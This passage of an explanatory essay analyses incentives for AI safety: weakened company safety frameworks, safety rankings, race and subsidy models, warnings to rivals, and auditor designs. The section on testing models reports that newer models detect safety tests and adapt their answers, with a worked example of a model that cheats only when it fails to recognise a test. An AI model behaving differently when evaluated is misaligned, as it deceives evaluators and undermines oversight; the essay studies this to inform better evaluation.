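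Vague promises are hard to break, and most companies wrote only that they "may consider" pausing development, or would do so "as appropriate". Two of the frameworks became vaguer while Stelling and colleagues were studying them. In February 2025, xAI committed to letting outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying the police immediately in certain cases. By August, it had dropped the first promise and changed the second to "may notify". Google DeepMind had set one of its limits at a model that could double the recent speed of AI progress. In the next version of its framework, it removed the number and allowed itself to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding whether to release it. Neither company clearly justified its changes.

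Anthropic made the most important change, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, on February 24, 2026. The original policy required it to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't put adequate protections in place first. Version 3.0 contains no such commitment. Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons:

- It had found the danger thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, which made it impossible to argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests weren't good enough to show that the risk was high.
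- Governments had moved slowly, and US policy had shifted toward competitiveness and growth.
- A single company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements. For the highest level of protection against theft, it would probably need help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, added that the old policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", Gallagher reports. Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic gave in to it. Even so, a company's pledge to pause if it finds a danger works like a bonus for a clean record, because the company loses money only if it reports the danger.

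Anthropic kept the protections it already had and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months. It also published a list of safety goals that it will grade itself on but isn't bound to meet. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, say their reaction was rather negative at first but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they think honesty about this is better than a pledge it wouldn't keep. They also point out that a footnote in the old policy allowed Anthropic to lower its protections if competitors lacked equivalent ones. Many people had believed the pledge was binding, and Anthropic hadn't corrected them.

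The new policy is hard to call safety-washing, because Anthropic announced the retreat and explained it at length. The criticism fits the years before 2026 better. Anthropic gained credit for a demanding pledge, let people think it was firmer than it was, and withdrew it before having to make the sacrifices it required. There is no evidence that Anthropic broke the pledge while it was in force.

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if they approached certain limits. Its reviewers called this "moving goalposts". Axios's *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concludes that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a lasting replacement.

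Laws that enforce companies' own promises may encourage weaker ones, because a company that promises less can be fined for less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million for each violation of it. According to Gallagher, just before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, thinner document to comply with it and left its more detailed voluntary policy outside the law's scope.

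### Promises that nobody checks

The White House commitments were vague too. Companies promised to protect children, for example, but the document doesn't define what counts as protecting them. Wang, Huang and colleagues gave Meta credit for this because it works with two child-protection organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation.

A company can hardly fall short of a promise worded that loosely, because almost any step in the right direction satisfies it. This makes safety-washing very hard to detect.

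The White House also did not set up a way to monitor what companies did after signing. Wang, Huang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making such promises, listing what they did to keep each one. This would be little burden for companies that intend to keep their word. A company should also report what it was already doing before it signed, since otherwise it can present old work as new.

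Some promises should stay flexible, because nobody knows which tests will be useful in two years, and a rule that requires today's tests could lead companies to keep running them after they stop working. But a company can still promise to have an outsider test every major model before release, and leave the choice of test open.

### Can public rankings be gamed?

A public ranking is supposed to make safety-washing harder, because experts check what customers can't. The Future of Life Institute publishes its index twice a year to press companies to improve. In the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The table shows the overall grades and those for two of the areas. "Existential safety" covers preparation for extreme dangers, such as losing control of advanced AI.

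| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D | F |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | F | D- | F |

Every company scored higher on information sharing than on existential safety. Publishing more documents is the easiest way to improve an overall grade. If the six areas counted equally, raising information sharing from a D to a B would lift a company's overall grade by a third of a point, about the difference between a C and a C+, without any change to its models. Publishing more is still useful, because outsiders need the information to check a company's other claims. But a customer who sees only the overall grade can't tell whether a company improved its safeguards or just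 published more documents.

The experts rely on public material and a voluntary survey of companies, so a company could improve its grade by writing stronger promises. Such promises are easiest to make for companies that don't expect to have to keep them. Stelling and colleagues found that on 16 of their 65 criteria, the strongest promise came from a company outside the five with the most capable models. They suggest that smaller companies may face less pressure to keep their promises.

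So far, companies show little sign of having learned to game the index. Anthropic, which came first with a C in 2024, still had only a C+ in 2026, and the reviewers noticed when companies weakened their pledges. Because the grades are low, no company can advertise an excellent result, although Anthropic can say that it came first. The index may lose value if companies start designing their policies around its indicators.

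Raters can test the models themselves instead of relying on promises that are easy to make, because a company can't change how a model behaves by rewriting a policy. But a developer could train its models on tasks like the ones in the test until they behave well on those tasks and no better elsewhere. Models may also recognize a test. OpenAI has said that its newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers, according to a December 2026 item on AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* page. AI models can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it, whereas Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize an emissions test.

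Good results are then hard to interpret. Suppose a rater measures how often models cheat on tasks, and one model never cheats when it recognizes a test but cheats 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognizes 96% of tests, its measured rate will be

0.04 × 20% = 0.8%

A model that can't recognize tests at all and cheats 4% of the time would look five times worse, although users would find it much more honest. A rater can't correct this comparison by running more tests of the same kind, because the model that recognizes tests would recognize those too.

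Raters could compare test results with records of what models do in ordinary use, much as emissions testers can measure cars on the road. Developers hold nearly all of those records and would have to share them with outsiders without exposing customers' private data. Until then, a low ranking is good evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use, since there is no obvious reason for a model to cheat only in tests, but a high ranking is weaker evidence.

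### A race to the top or a shield from regulation

Anthropic has long argued that a company can improve the whole industry by earning credit for safety. When it published its first policy, it hoped to start a "race to the top" in which competitors would adopt similar protections to avoid looking worse. It also hoped governments would turn the best of these practices into law.

Some of this happened. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months, and several companies later added filters like Anthropic's to block help with biological weapons. California, New York and the European Union now require frontier developers to have frameworks of this kind. Zvi Mowshowitz, a critic of the 2026 revision, credits Anthropic in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* with getting its two main competitors to write frameworks and with the idea behind the state laws. Anthropic also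 says that its policy pushed its staff to build the stronger safeguards it switched on in May 2025.

The opposing view is that credit for safety protects companies from regulation, because lawmakers see less need to control an industry that seems to control itself. Responsible Care may have given the chemical industry this kind of protection. In AI, supporters of this view can point to the same state laws that Anthropic counts as a success. Those laws let each company write the rules it must follow and judge whether it has followed them. A $1 million fine is also tiny for a company like OpenAI, which Gallagher reports was worth $730 billion.

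Some people in the industry want to avoid regulation. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) describes a political fund that started with more than $100 million from donors, including OpenAI's Greg Brockman, to discourage it. This shows what the donors wanted, but not that safety promises helped them get it. If such promises effectively protected a company from regulation, it would have less need to spend money on elections.

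If safety promises shield AI companies from regulation, they haven't done so very well lately. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), members of Congress had proposed three serious bills on frontier AI by December 4, 2026. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, give the government power to block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place. But none has become law, and the promises may have delayed such bills by two or three years, which would matter a great deal in a field that changes so fast.

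Better evidence could help to separate the two theories. If there is a race to the top, competitors should copy the expensive parts of a leader's policy as well as the document. The filters against biological weapons are the best example so far, but other companies may have added them because they feared an attack or a lawsuit. A researcher could check whether companies that compete with Anthropic for customers and staff added such protections sooner than companies that don't.

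How a company responds to new laws is another clue. A company that wants competitors to match its standards should ask lawmakers to make its own promises binding on everyone. Anthropic's record is mixed. It endorsed SB 53 but then used the thinner document to comply with it. Williams and Freund think Anthropic should push harder for regulation, since it says it can't adopt strict protections unless its competitors do too.

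The timing of safety promises could be the most useful evidence of whether companies make them mainly to avoid regulation. If they do, we would expect companies to make promises when regulation looks likely and weaken them when the threat fades. So far, companies have done this. They made promises in 2023, when governments were paying close attention, and retreated in early 2026, when the US government was more focused on growth. But this history also fits Anthropic's explanation that it couldn't keep up protections its competitors lacked.

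The bills in Congress offer a better test. If companies restore their pause pledges while the bills are under debate and drop them again if the bills fail, that would support the shield theory. Backing the bills and keeping the stronger protections even after a defeat would instead support the race to the top. Lawmakers' reasons for their votes would also be evidence, especially if opponents cite the companies' promises.

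None of this would show whether the companies with the best reputations have safer models. Outside auditors might be able to show this, and Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on advanced AI has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire them. But if the auditors check only whether each company followed its own framework, the company with the vaguest promises will pass most easily.

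## Rewards for safety when AI developers are racing

A reward given to one AI company can also change what its competitors do. If a grant makes a careful company stronger, its rivals may cut corners to keep up, and the overall danger to people may increase even though the company with the grant became safer. Researchers have studied this mostly with mathematical models, because they can't compare the same AI industry with and without a subsidy.

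### The basic race

In the simplest models, two companies develop the same technology, and each can work safely or unsafely. Safe work is slower and costs more, and the company that finishes first takes most of the gain. Unsafe work may lead to a disaster.

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020), in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives*, give safe work a speed of 1 and unsafe work a speed of s. A company that always works unsafely has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out everything it has won. Two safe companies finish together and split the prize. Two unsafe companies also split it, but they get it s times as fast. If the prize is large, both would therefore do better by working safely when

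s × (1 − p) < 1

But an unsafe company that races a safe one takes the whole prize. Suppose a company meets safe and unsafe competitors equally often. If it works unsafely, it wins a whole prize against the safe competitor and half a prize against the unsafe one. If it works safely, it wins half a prize against the safe competitor and nothing against the unsafe one. Before counting speed and disasters, unsafe work therefore wins three times as much, and safe work pays better only when

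3s × (1 − p) < 1

Companies in the model tend to copy whatever has paid others well, so safe work usually takes over only if it meets this stricter condition. If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two conditions give the following results:

| Chance of disaster from unsafe work | What is best for the companies as a group | What they end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
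| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

Han and colleagues conclude that only the middle row calls for rewards or penalties. This conclusion depends on their model's assumption that a disaster harms only the company that caused it, which can make a 30% chance of disaster a reasonable gamble. If a disaster also hurt the public, unsafe work could be a terrible choice in the top row too.

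### Helping safe developers or slowing unsafe ones

Han and colleagues studied rewards that speed a company up and penalties that slow it down, both given by other developers. A safe company can help another safe one, for example by sharing knowledge or staff, or slow down an unsafe one by reporting it to the authorities or refusing to work with it. Either way, the company that acts loses some of its own speed.

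Penalties can work even when they cost the punisher as much speed as they take from the unsafe company. If they are strong enough to stop the unsafe company altogether, they favor safe work throughout the middle row of the table. Rewards work only if the recipient gains more speed than the giver loses. The chance of disaster above which rewarding companies can displace unsafe ones is

1 − (1 + gain − loss) / 3s

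With s = 1.5, this threshold falls from 78% to 44% if a reward adds 3 to the recipient's speed and takes 1.5 from the giver's. If the recipient gains only as much speed as the giver loses, the threshold stays at 78%. Companies that give rewards stay rare because a safe company does better by accepting rewards and giving none. Even so, the few companies that give rewards can start a shift from unsafe to safe work.

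In the middle row, rewards beat penalties only when giving a reward slows the giver down but speeds up the recipient by much more. The stronger argument for rewards comes from the top row, where very effective penalties stop companies from taking risks that would have benefited the group, while rewards do not. Han and colleagues therefore recommend rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and penalties when it is clearly dangerous.

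I would be wary of making that advice a rule for AI, because the model counts overregulation as a loss but leaves out harm to outsiders.

If most of the harm would fall on the public, uncertainty about the danger is a reason for penalties as well. The model also assumes that safe companies never cause disasters, however fast they go, so a reward that speeds them up cannot backfire there. In reality, companies with good safety records still build dangerous systems.

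The results also depend on who competes with whom. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, simulated the same race on networks in which a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. Unsafe work became much less common, and regulation was needed much less often. Giving every developer the same small number of competitors made almost no difference. These findings are only mildly reassuring, because the leading AI companies all compete with one another, which is closer to the original model.

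### Subsidizing the more careful company

A government or cloud provider can help a developer by making its computing cheaper. The developer can use that computing to make its AI safer or more powerful. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modeled companies that buy computing and divide it between the two. A company's chance of winning the race is its share of the total performance, and a disaster costs everyone. The odds that a company avoids causing one are

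odds = A × (computing spent on safety)^α / (performance)^θ

where performance grows with the computing spent on it, raised to the power β. A is how productive safety work is, α is how quickly safety improves with more computing, and θ is how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more powerful.

If a company doubles all its computing and divides it in the same proportions as before, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the chance of a disaster is 10%. Doubling the computing raises that chance to 11.7% if θ is 1.5, but lowers it to 8.5% if θ is 0.5. For identical companies, Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper computing lowers safety when θ is greater than α/β. Nobody knows whether θ is that high for advanced AI.

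When only one company gets the discount, a small discount can lower safety, because competitors cut corners to keep up. A very large discount raises safety, because competitors no longer have a realistic chance of winning and the subsidized company can stop hurrying. This assumes that the company cares about winning and not about having powerful AI sooner for its own sake. A very large discount also leaves a single company in control of the technology, which is a serious danger if the funder has misjudged that company.

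Jensen and colleagues found that subsidizing the more careful company often makes things worse when the companies differ only somewhat. In the model, subsidizing the more careful company is reliably better than subsidizing its competitor only if the competitor greatly underestimates how hard safety is and no company except the winner of the race can cause a disaster.

Helping the less careful company can even be safer than helping the more careful one. A company that fears disasters more than its rival won't cut many corners to catch up if the rival is subsidized. The less careful company will, so giving it the lead removes some of its reason to rush. But this policy would reward carelessness if companies anticipated it, a possibility the model doesn't include.

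Jensen and colleagues tested these claims numerically at many parameter values but did not prove them. They also studied unconditional discounts. A discount that a company kept only by meeting a safety standard might work better, though the funder would need a way to check that the company met it.

### When competition increases spending on safety

Competition can make companies spend more on safety if they pay for their own accidents. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, modeled a company that supplies an AI model to several competing businesses. For example, travel agencies might use a chatbot that could give a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking. The agency pays for the mistake, so a safer chatbot lowers its costs and helps it take business from other agencies. As a result, the agencies spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total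 profit.

The supplier may spend too little. Its safety work benefits every agency, but it can recover only part of that benefit through its fees.

Subsidizing the supplier does not always make the chatbots safer, though. In Tsoy's model, agencies add whatever safety work they need to reach the level that is most profitable for them. Suppose that level is 100 units and the supplier provides 30, so each agency adds 70. If a subsidy gets the supplier to provide 50, each agency adds only 50, and the chatbots are no safer than before. The subsidy doesn't improve safety until the supplier provides so much that the agencies stop adding anything. Until then, subsidizing the agencies' own safety work does make the chatbots safer.

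Tsoy's results cover everyday errors, not catastrophes. The level of safety that maximizes profit can also be too low for customers, because profit doesn't account for the harm they suffer. The results differ from those of race models mainly because of who bears the losses from accidents and when. A travel agency loses money soon after its chatbot makes a mistake, and it gets no enormous prize for being the first to use one.

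### What rivals learn from a safety warning

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that its unreleased model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious security flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave the model to 11 partner organizations and more than 40 others so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers did (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). It also promised them up to $100 million worth of free use.

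The warning was also good advertising for the model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic wrote that it had the highest scores of any model on a variety of coding tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute confirmed in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it was a step up from earlier models. According to *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026), OpenAI's chief executive called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing".

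Ding uses the episode to illustrate how a warning that helps defenders may also lead competitors to infer that they are falling behind. Soon after the announcement, OpenAI expanded its program for giving security professionals access to its models, but it had started that program in February. Ding does not claim that the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule, and public records can't show whether it did. There is better evidence that companies react to news of progress more broadly. OpenAI reported starting work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous problem in mathematics, within days of hearing rumors of a breakthrough elsewhere.

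Anthropic published its model's test scores, so competitors didn't have to guess how good it was. In Ding's model, a warning proves only that a danger exists, and the rival has to infer the rest. Events happen in this order:

1. A lab tests its AI and finds solid evidence of a dangerous capability. It may or may not also have reached a technical milestone that puts it ahead, though not so far ahead that its rival can't catch up.
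2. The lab learns what a warning would cost it, for example to verify the finding and remove details that would help attackers. It then warns the public or stays silent. It cannot fake a warning.
3. If it warns, defenders act, and an accident becomes less likely.
4. The rival sees whether there was a warning and decides whether to speed up its own research. Speeding up makes an accident more likely and costs the first lab money, especially if that lab was ahead.

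A warning gives the rival reasons both to slow down and to speed up. It confirms a danger that makes rushing riskier, but it also suggests that the sender is ahead, because dangerous findings are more common in advanced projects.

Labs that are ahead have the most to lose if the rival speeds up, so they warn less often. This limits how often the rival speeds up after a warning. If it always did, so many leading labs would stay silent that most warnings would come from labs that were not ahead, and the rival would no longer benefit from speeding up. If it never did, leading labs would warn freely, and the rival would benefit from speeding up again. In the model's equilibrium, the rival speeds up after only some warnings, at a rate that leaves it indifferent between speeding up and not.

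### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented, but the formulas are Ding's.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| q | Share of labs with a dangerous finding that are ahead | 0.6 |
| u | Chance that the sender is ahead at which speeding up starts to pay for the rival | 0.5 |
| K_L | Loss to a lab that is not ahead if the rival speeds up | 2 |
| K_H | Loss to a lab that is ahead if the rival speeds up | 4 |
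| C | Highest possible cost of issuing a warning (all costs from 0 to C are equally likely) | 20 |
| L | The lab's own loss from an accident | 5 |
| σ | How much a warning reduces the probability of an accident | 0.1 |
| d₁ | How much the rival's speeding up increases that probability | 0.2 |

The lab's benefit from warning, b, is the accident loss it expects to avoid plus any subsidy:

b = L × σ + subsidy = 0.5 + subsidy

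The rival speeds up after every warning once b reaches

K_H + (1 − q) × u × (K_H − K_L) / (q − u) = 4 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 2 / 0.1 = 8

Below that level, the rival speeds up after a share x = b/8 of warnings. A lab warns if b exceeds the cost of the warning plus the lab's expected loss from the rival's reaction. The share of labs that warn is therefore (b − K_H × x)/C, or 2.5b%, among those that are ahead, and (b − K_L × x)/C, or 3.75b%, among the others. Since 60% of labs are ahead, labs warn in 3b% of cases with a dangerous finding.

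Each warning lowers the probability of an accident by 0.1, but raises it by 0.2 if the rival speeds up. Averaged over all cases with a dangerous finding, the probability changes by

0.03b × (0.2 × b/8 − 0.1) = −0.003b + 0.00075b²

| Subsidy | Dangerous findings that lead to a warning | Warnings after which the rival speeds up | Change in accident risk (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5% | 6% | −0.13 |
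| 1.5 | 6% | 25% | −0.30 |
| 3 | 10.5% | 44% | −0.13 |
| 3.5 | 12% | 50% | 0 |
| 5.5 | 18% | 75% | +0.90 |

A subsidy of 1.5 is best. Above 3, it backfires, and accidents are more likely than with no subsidy. Above 3.5, they are more likely than if nobody could issue warnings.

A funder who counted warnings would miss this, because a subsidy of 3.5 produces eight times as many warnings as no subsidy. Checking their quality wouldn't help either, because only the rival's behavior gets worse. Every warning describes a real danger, and at every subsidy in the table, half of the warnings come from labs that are ahead.

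Ding found that voluntary warnings always reduce accident risk when a lab gains nothing from warning except a lower chance of an accident that would also hurt it. Such a lab won't warn if it expects the rival's reaction to add more risk than the help to defenders removes. A subsidy removes this safeguard, and so can good publicity or legal protection for labs that disclose dangers. A lab may therefore warn too readily even without a subsidy if warnings win it customers.

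The best subsidy also depends on how much the lab would lose from an accident. If that loss were 35 instead of 5, and the lab's purely commercial losses stayed the same, the best subsidy would be zero. A funder would have to know a company's private losses to set the amount well, and the company would have a reason to understate them.

At subsidies up to 1.5, the model has another possible outcome, in which no lab ever warns because each expects its rival to treat a warning as proof that the lab giving it is ahead. Ding considers this unlikely to last, because labs that aren't ahead would gain most from starting to warn. A cautious funder could rule out this outcome by paying slightly more than 1.5, with almost no loss of safety.

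The result reverses if the leader is too far ahead to catch, because news of its progress would then discourage the rival. A warning also wouldn't make the rival speed up if the confirmed danger frightened it enough, which in the model means u is at least q. Nobody has measured u or q for a real AI company.

### Warning defenders in confidence

A lab could tell defenders about a danger without telling its competitors. If confidential reports never leaked and worked as well as public ones, the rival would have nothing to react to. In the example, labs would report 5b% of their dangerous findings, and a subsidy of 1.5 would reduce accident risk by 1 percentage point, compared with 0.3 points for public warnings. A larger subsidy would reduce the risk further.

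Ding found that confidential reports can help even though they usually reach fewer defenders. In a separate numerical example, adding a confidential channel that was a third less effective cut the share of public warnings that led the rival to speed up from 61% to 8%. The total reduction in accident risk became more than six times as large. If the rival often reacted to public warnings, all leading labs would report confidentially instead. Public warnings would then come only from labs that weren't ahead, and the rival would have no reason to speed up in response. The rival therefore reacts only rarely.

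This only works if the subsidy is the same, or nearly the same, for both kinds of report. If public warnings earn much more, leading labs will keep issuing them. Confidentiality can also prevent people at risk from protecting themselves, as Uber's secret payment to data thieves did. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic combined the two approaches by announcing the danger but withholding the details of unfixed flaws.

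### Paying for safety without slowing the race

Rewards for safety work may do little about the risks of speed itself. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three labs racing from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing labs complete this transition in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule held all three to the pace that maximized their joint gains, the transition would take 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

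Making every lab raise the share of its computing used for safety from 5% to 25% would cut it only to 53.6%. Paying one lab to slow down would also achieve much less than the common rule, because its rivals would slow only part of the way. Gan applies the same reasoning to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed on September 29, 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but doesn't limit their speed, so in the model they race as before.

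In Gan's model, labs would slow to the common pace if they all published their research findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. This is consistent with Ding, because a rival has a reason to hurry if it learns only that it is behind, but not if it receives the findings and so catches up. Real companies would publish late or withhold some findings, and foreign competitors could use what they published.

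Gan took the 18 months and the 75% as assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and then set the strength of competition so that the labs in the model would race that hard. The model is useful for comparing policies under those assumptions, but it can't show that real labs are racing that fast or that the danger is that great.

### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play the race for money. They paired participants online and analyzed 2,888 decisions by 338 of them. In each round, a player moved 1 step by choosing safe development or 1.5 steps by choosing unsafe development, which also had a higher immediate payoff. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20% chance of ending after each round from the fifth on. The player ahead at the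 end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split them.

A winner who had made unsafe choices could lose everything. The risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, for a winner who had always chosen unsafe development, and half that for one who had chosen it half the time. The table compares players' choices with what a pair would earn on average by always making the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Points each if both are always safe | Points each if both are always unsafe | Share of choices that were unsafe |
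|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 56.4% |

At the highest risk, two safe players would earn over eight times as much as two unsafe ones, yet players still chose unsafe development more than half the time. The rules help explain why. In a nine-round game against someone who is always safe, a player who makes a single unsafe choice wins the whole prize, with only a 10% risk of losing it even in the 90% group. That player would earn about 99 points on average instead of 59. Both players therefore had an incentive to be slightly less safe than their opponent.

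The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and that their general attitude to risk would affect their choices, but the results supported neither prediction. They added the 10% group later, and its higher rate of unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant once they accounted for players' nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

The clearest pattern was that players copied each other. The odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had made one. The evidence for the paper's title is weaker, because being behind was linked to more unsafe choices only in some versions of the analysis, and mainly when both players had just made safe choices. The researchers looked for these patterns after their predictions had failed, so another experiment should confirm them before anyone relies on them.

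If players do copy each other, a reward that persuades one company to be safer could also make its rival safer, the opposite of what happens in Jensen and colleagues' model after a modest subsidy. The experiment didn't include any rewards, so it can't show which effect would be stronger. Adding a subsidy for one player or a payment for public warnings would be a fairly cheap way to find out. Using AI models as players would cost even less, but the results might be misleading. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) ran the same race with leading language models and found that they played in more extreme ways than people do.

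Nobody has tested any of these rewards on real AI developers. Ding suggests that an oversight body could collect companies' test results confidentially and compare them with their public warnings, which would show whether leading labs stay silent more often. To find out whether a warning made a rival speed up, researchers would need the rival's schedule from before the warning. They would also have to distinguish faster research from defensive steps, such as OpenAI's decision to give more security professionals access to its models.

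## How to design rewards for AI safety

For now, anyone designing a safety reward for AI developers has to borrow designs that have worked in other fields. Some of the best evidence comes from factories in western India, where researchers changed who chose and paid the pollution auditors.

### Who picks the auditor and who pays

The Indian state of Gujarat requires its most polluting plants to submit an audit every year. Normally each plant hired its own auditor, who had to please the plant to get hired again. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit, less than it cost to take and analyze the samples, and many auditors evidently skipped that work.

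Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment they ran with the state regulator at 473 plants. They changed four things at a random half of the plants:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
2. A common fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a small profit.
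3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that pollution was within the legal limit, often by giving a figure just below it. The new system cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, so the average plant under the new system polluted less than about 58% of plants under the old one. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the regulator. Duflo and colleagues had independent agencies measure pollution at both groups of plants after the last audits, so the measured drop doesn't depend on the auditors'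 honesty.

Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so Gujarat didn't need to find more honest people. To keep auditors honest, the state already required them to renew their certification every two years, limited them to three years in a row at any one plant, and could ban them for false reports.

Because the experiment tested the four changes together, it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. An auditor who is paid more but never spot-checked can keep the extra pay and still take bribes. If plants still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even with spot-checks. A government that copies only the cheapest of the four changes may see very little improvement. 3ie, which helped fund the study, credits it with improving Gujarat's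 audit system.

Honest audits cost almost twice as much in fees, and the spot-checks cost extra. AI audits would be harder to check. Two engineers who sample the same chimney should get similar readings, but two teams that test an AI model for dangerous abilities may disagree because one is better at it. Random assignment also requires a pool of competent auditors. In a letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), technology trade groups called the supply of AI auditors "virtually non-existent".

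### Paying inspectors to keep watching

Paying inspectors for each unsafe company they catch can fail. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) explains why, using a version of the race model in which every AI company must have a private inspector. A careful inspector spends 1 unit on good testing methods and catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, while a careless one spends nothing and catches nobody. Companies see how careful their inspector is before they decide how safely to work.

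The government can offer a bounty, which pays the inspector only for catching unsafe conduct, or a vigilant incentive, which pays unless the government finds that the inspector missed unsafe conduct it should have caught. The table shows what inspectors earn, after costs, if the payment is 1.2 units.

| How companies behave | Bounty, careful inspector | Bounty, careless inspector | Vigilant incentive, careful inspector | Vigilant incentive, careless inspector |
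|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only if the inspector is careful | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

The bottom row describes companies that inspection can deter. With a bounty, these companies work safely when the inspector is careful, so the inspector catches nobody and loses money. It then stops spending on good methods, and the companies go back to unsafe work. A larger bounty doesn't help, because a careful inspector still has nobody to catch. With a vigilant incentive, the careful inspector earns 0.2 and the careless one earns nothing.

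For the vigilant incentive to work in that row, the payment g must satisfy

g > k / (1 − q²)

where k is the extra cost of careful inspection and q is the chance that a careless inspector catches an unsafe company anyway. The chance is squared because each inspector covers two competing companies and keeps its payment only if it catches both. If q is zero, as in the table, the payment only has to exceed 1. If q is 50%, it has to exceed 1.33.

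Inspectors can still grow lax under vigilant incentives. When companies are safe regardless of who inspects them, a careless inspector earns more than a careful one, so inspectors become less careful and some companies eventually take advantage. Careful inspectors also lose money if companies stay unsafe whatever inspectors do, unless the payment is above about 2.8. Bova and colleagues consider this useful because it stops inspectors from slowing companies down when the risk is worth taking. But their basic model, like Han and colleagues', leaves out harm to the public. When Bova and colleagues added large public harms, overregulation mattered much less and bigger payments became worthwhile.

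The hardest condition to meet in practice is that the government must find out what inspectors missed. In the model, it always does. If it found out only one time in five, a careless inspector in the bottom row would earn 0.96 on average and a careful one 0.2. The payment would then have to be more than five times the cost of careful inspection. The alternatives are for the government to monitor AI companies closely itself, or for inspectors to risk losing more than their fee, which could discourage them from taking part.

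Bounties suit software bugs, but they are a poor way to pay for inspection when companies choose whether to be unsafe. Programmers create most bugs by accident and keep creating them however many skilled people are looking, so good bug hunters don't run out of work. Inspectors who deter deliberate violations leave themselves fewer to find. Bova and colleagues add that a bounty gives inspectors a reason to exaggerate, and that rating inspectors as more trustworthy when they report more violations works like a bounty.

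### Protecting people who report their own mistakes

Inspectors will miss some dangers that only the people involved know about. In December 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a Virginia mountain while approaching an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

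The US Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to spread such warnings. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for it, but NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, collects the reports and removes the names. In return for reporting, a pilot who broke a rule can escape a fine or suspension. The FAA can still put the violation on record, and it sets strict conditions:

- The violation was unintentional and involved no crime or accident.
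- It did not show that the pilot was unfit to fly.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
- The pilot reported within 10 days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

The deadline makes pilots report before they know whether the FAA will catch them. The words "should have known" also deny protection to people who avoid finding out.

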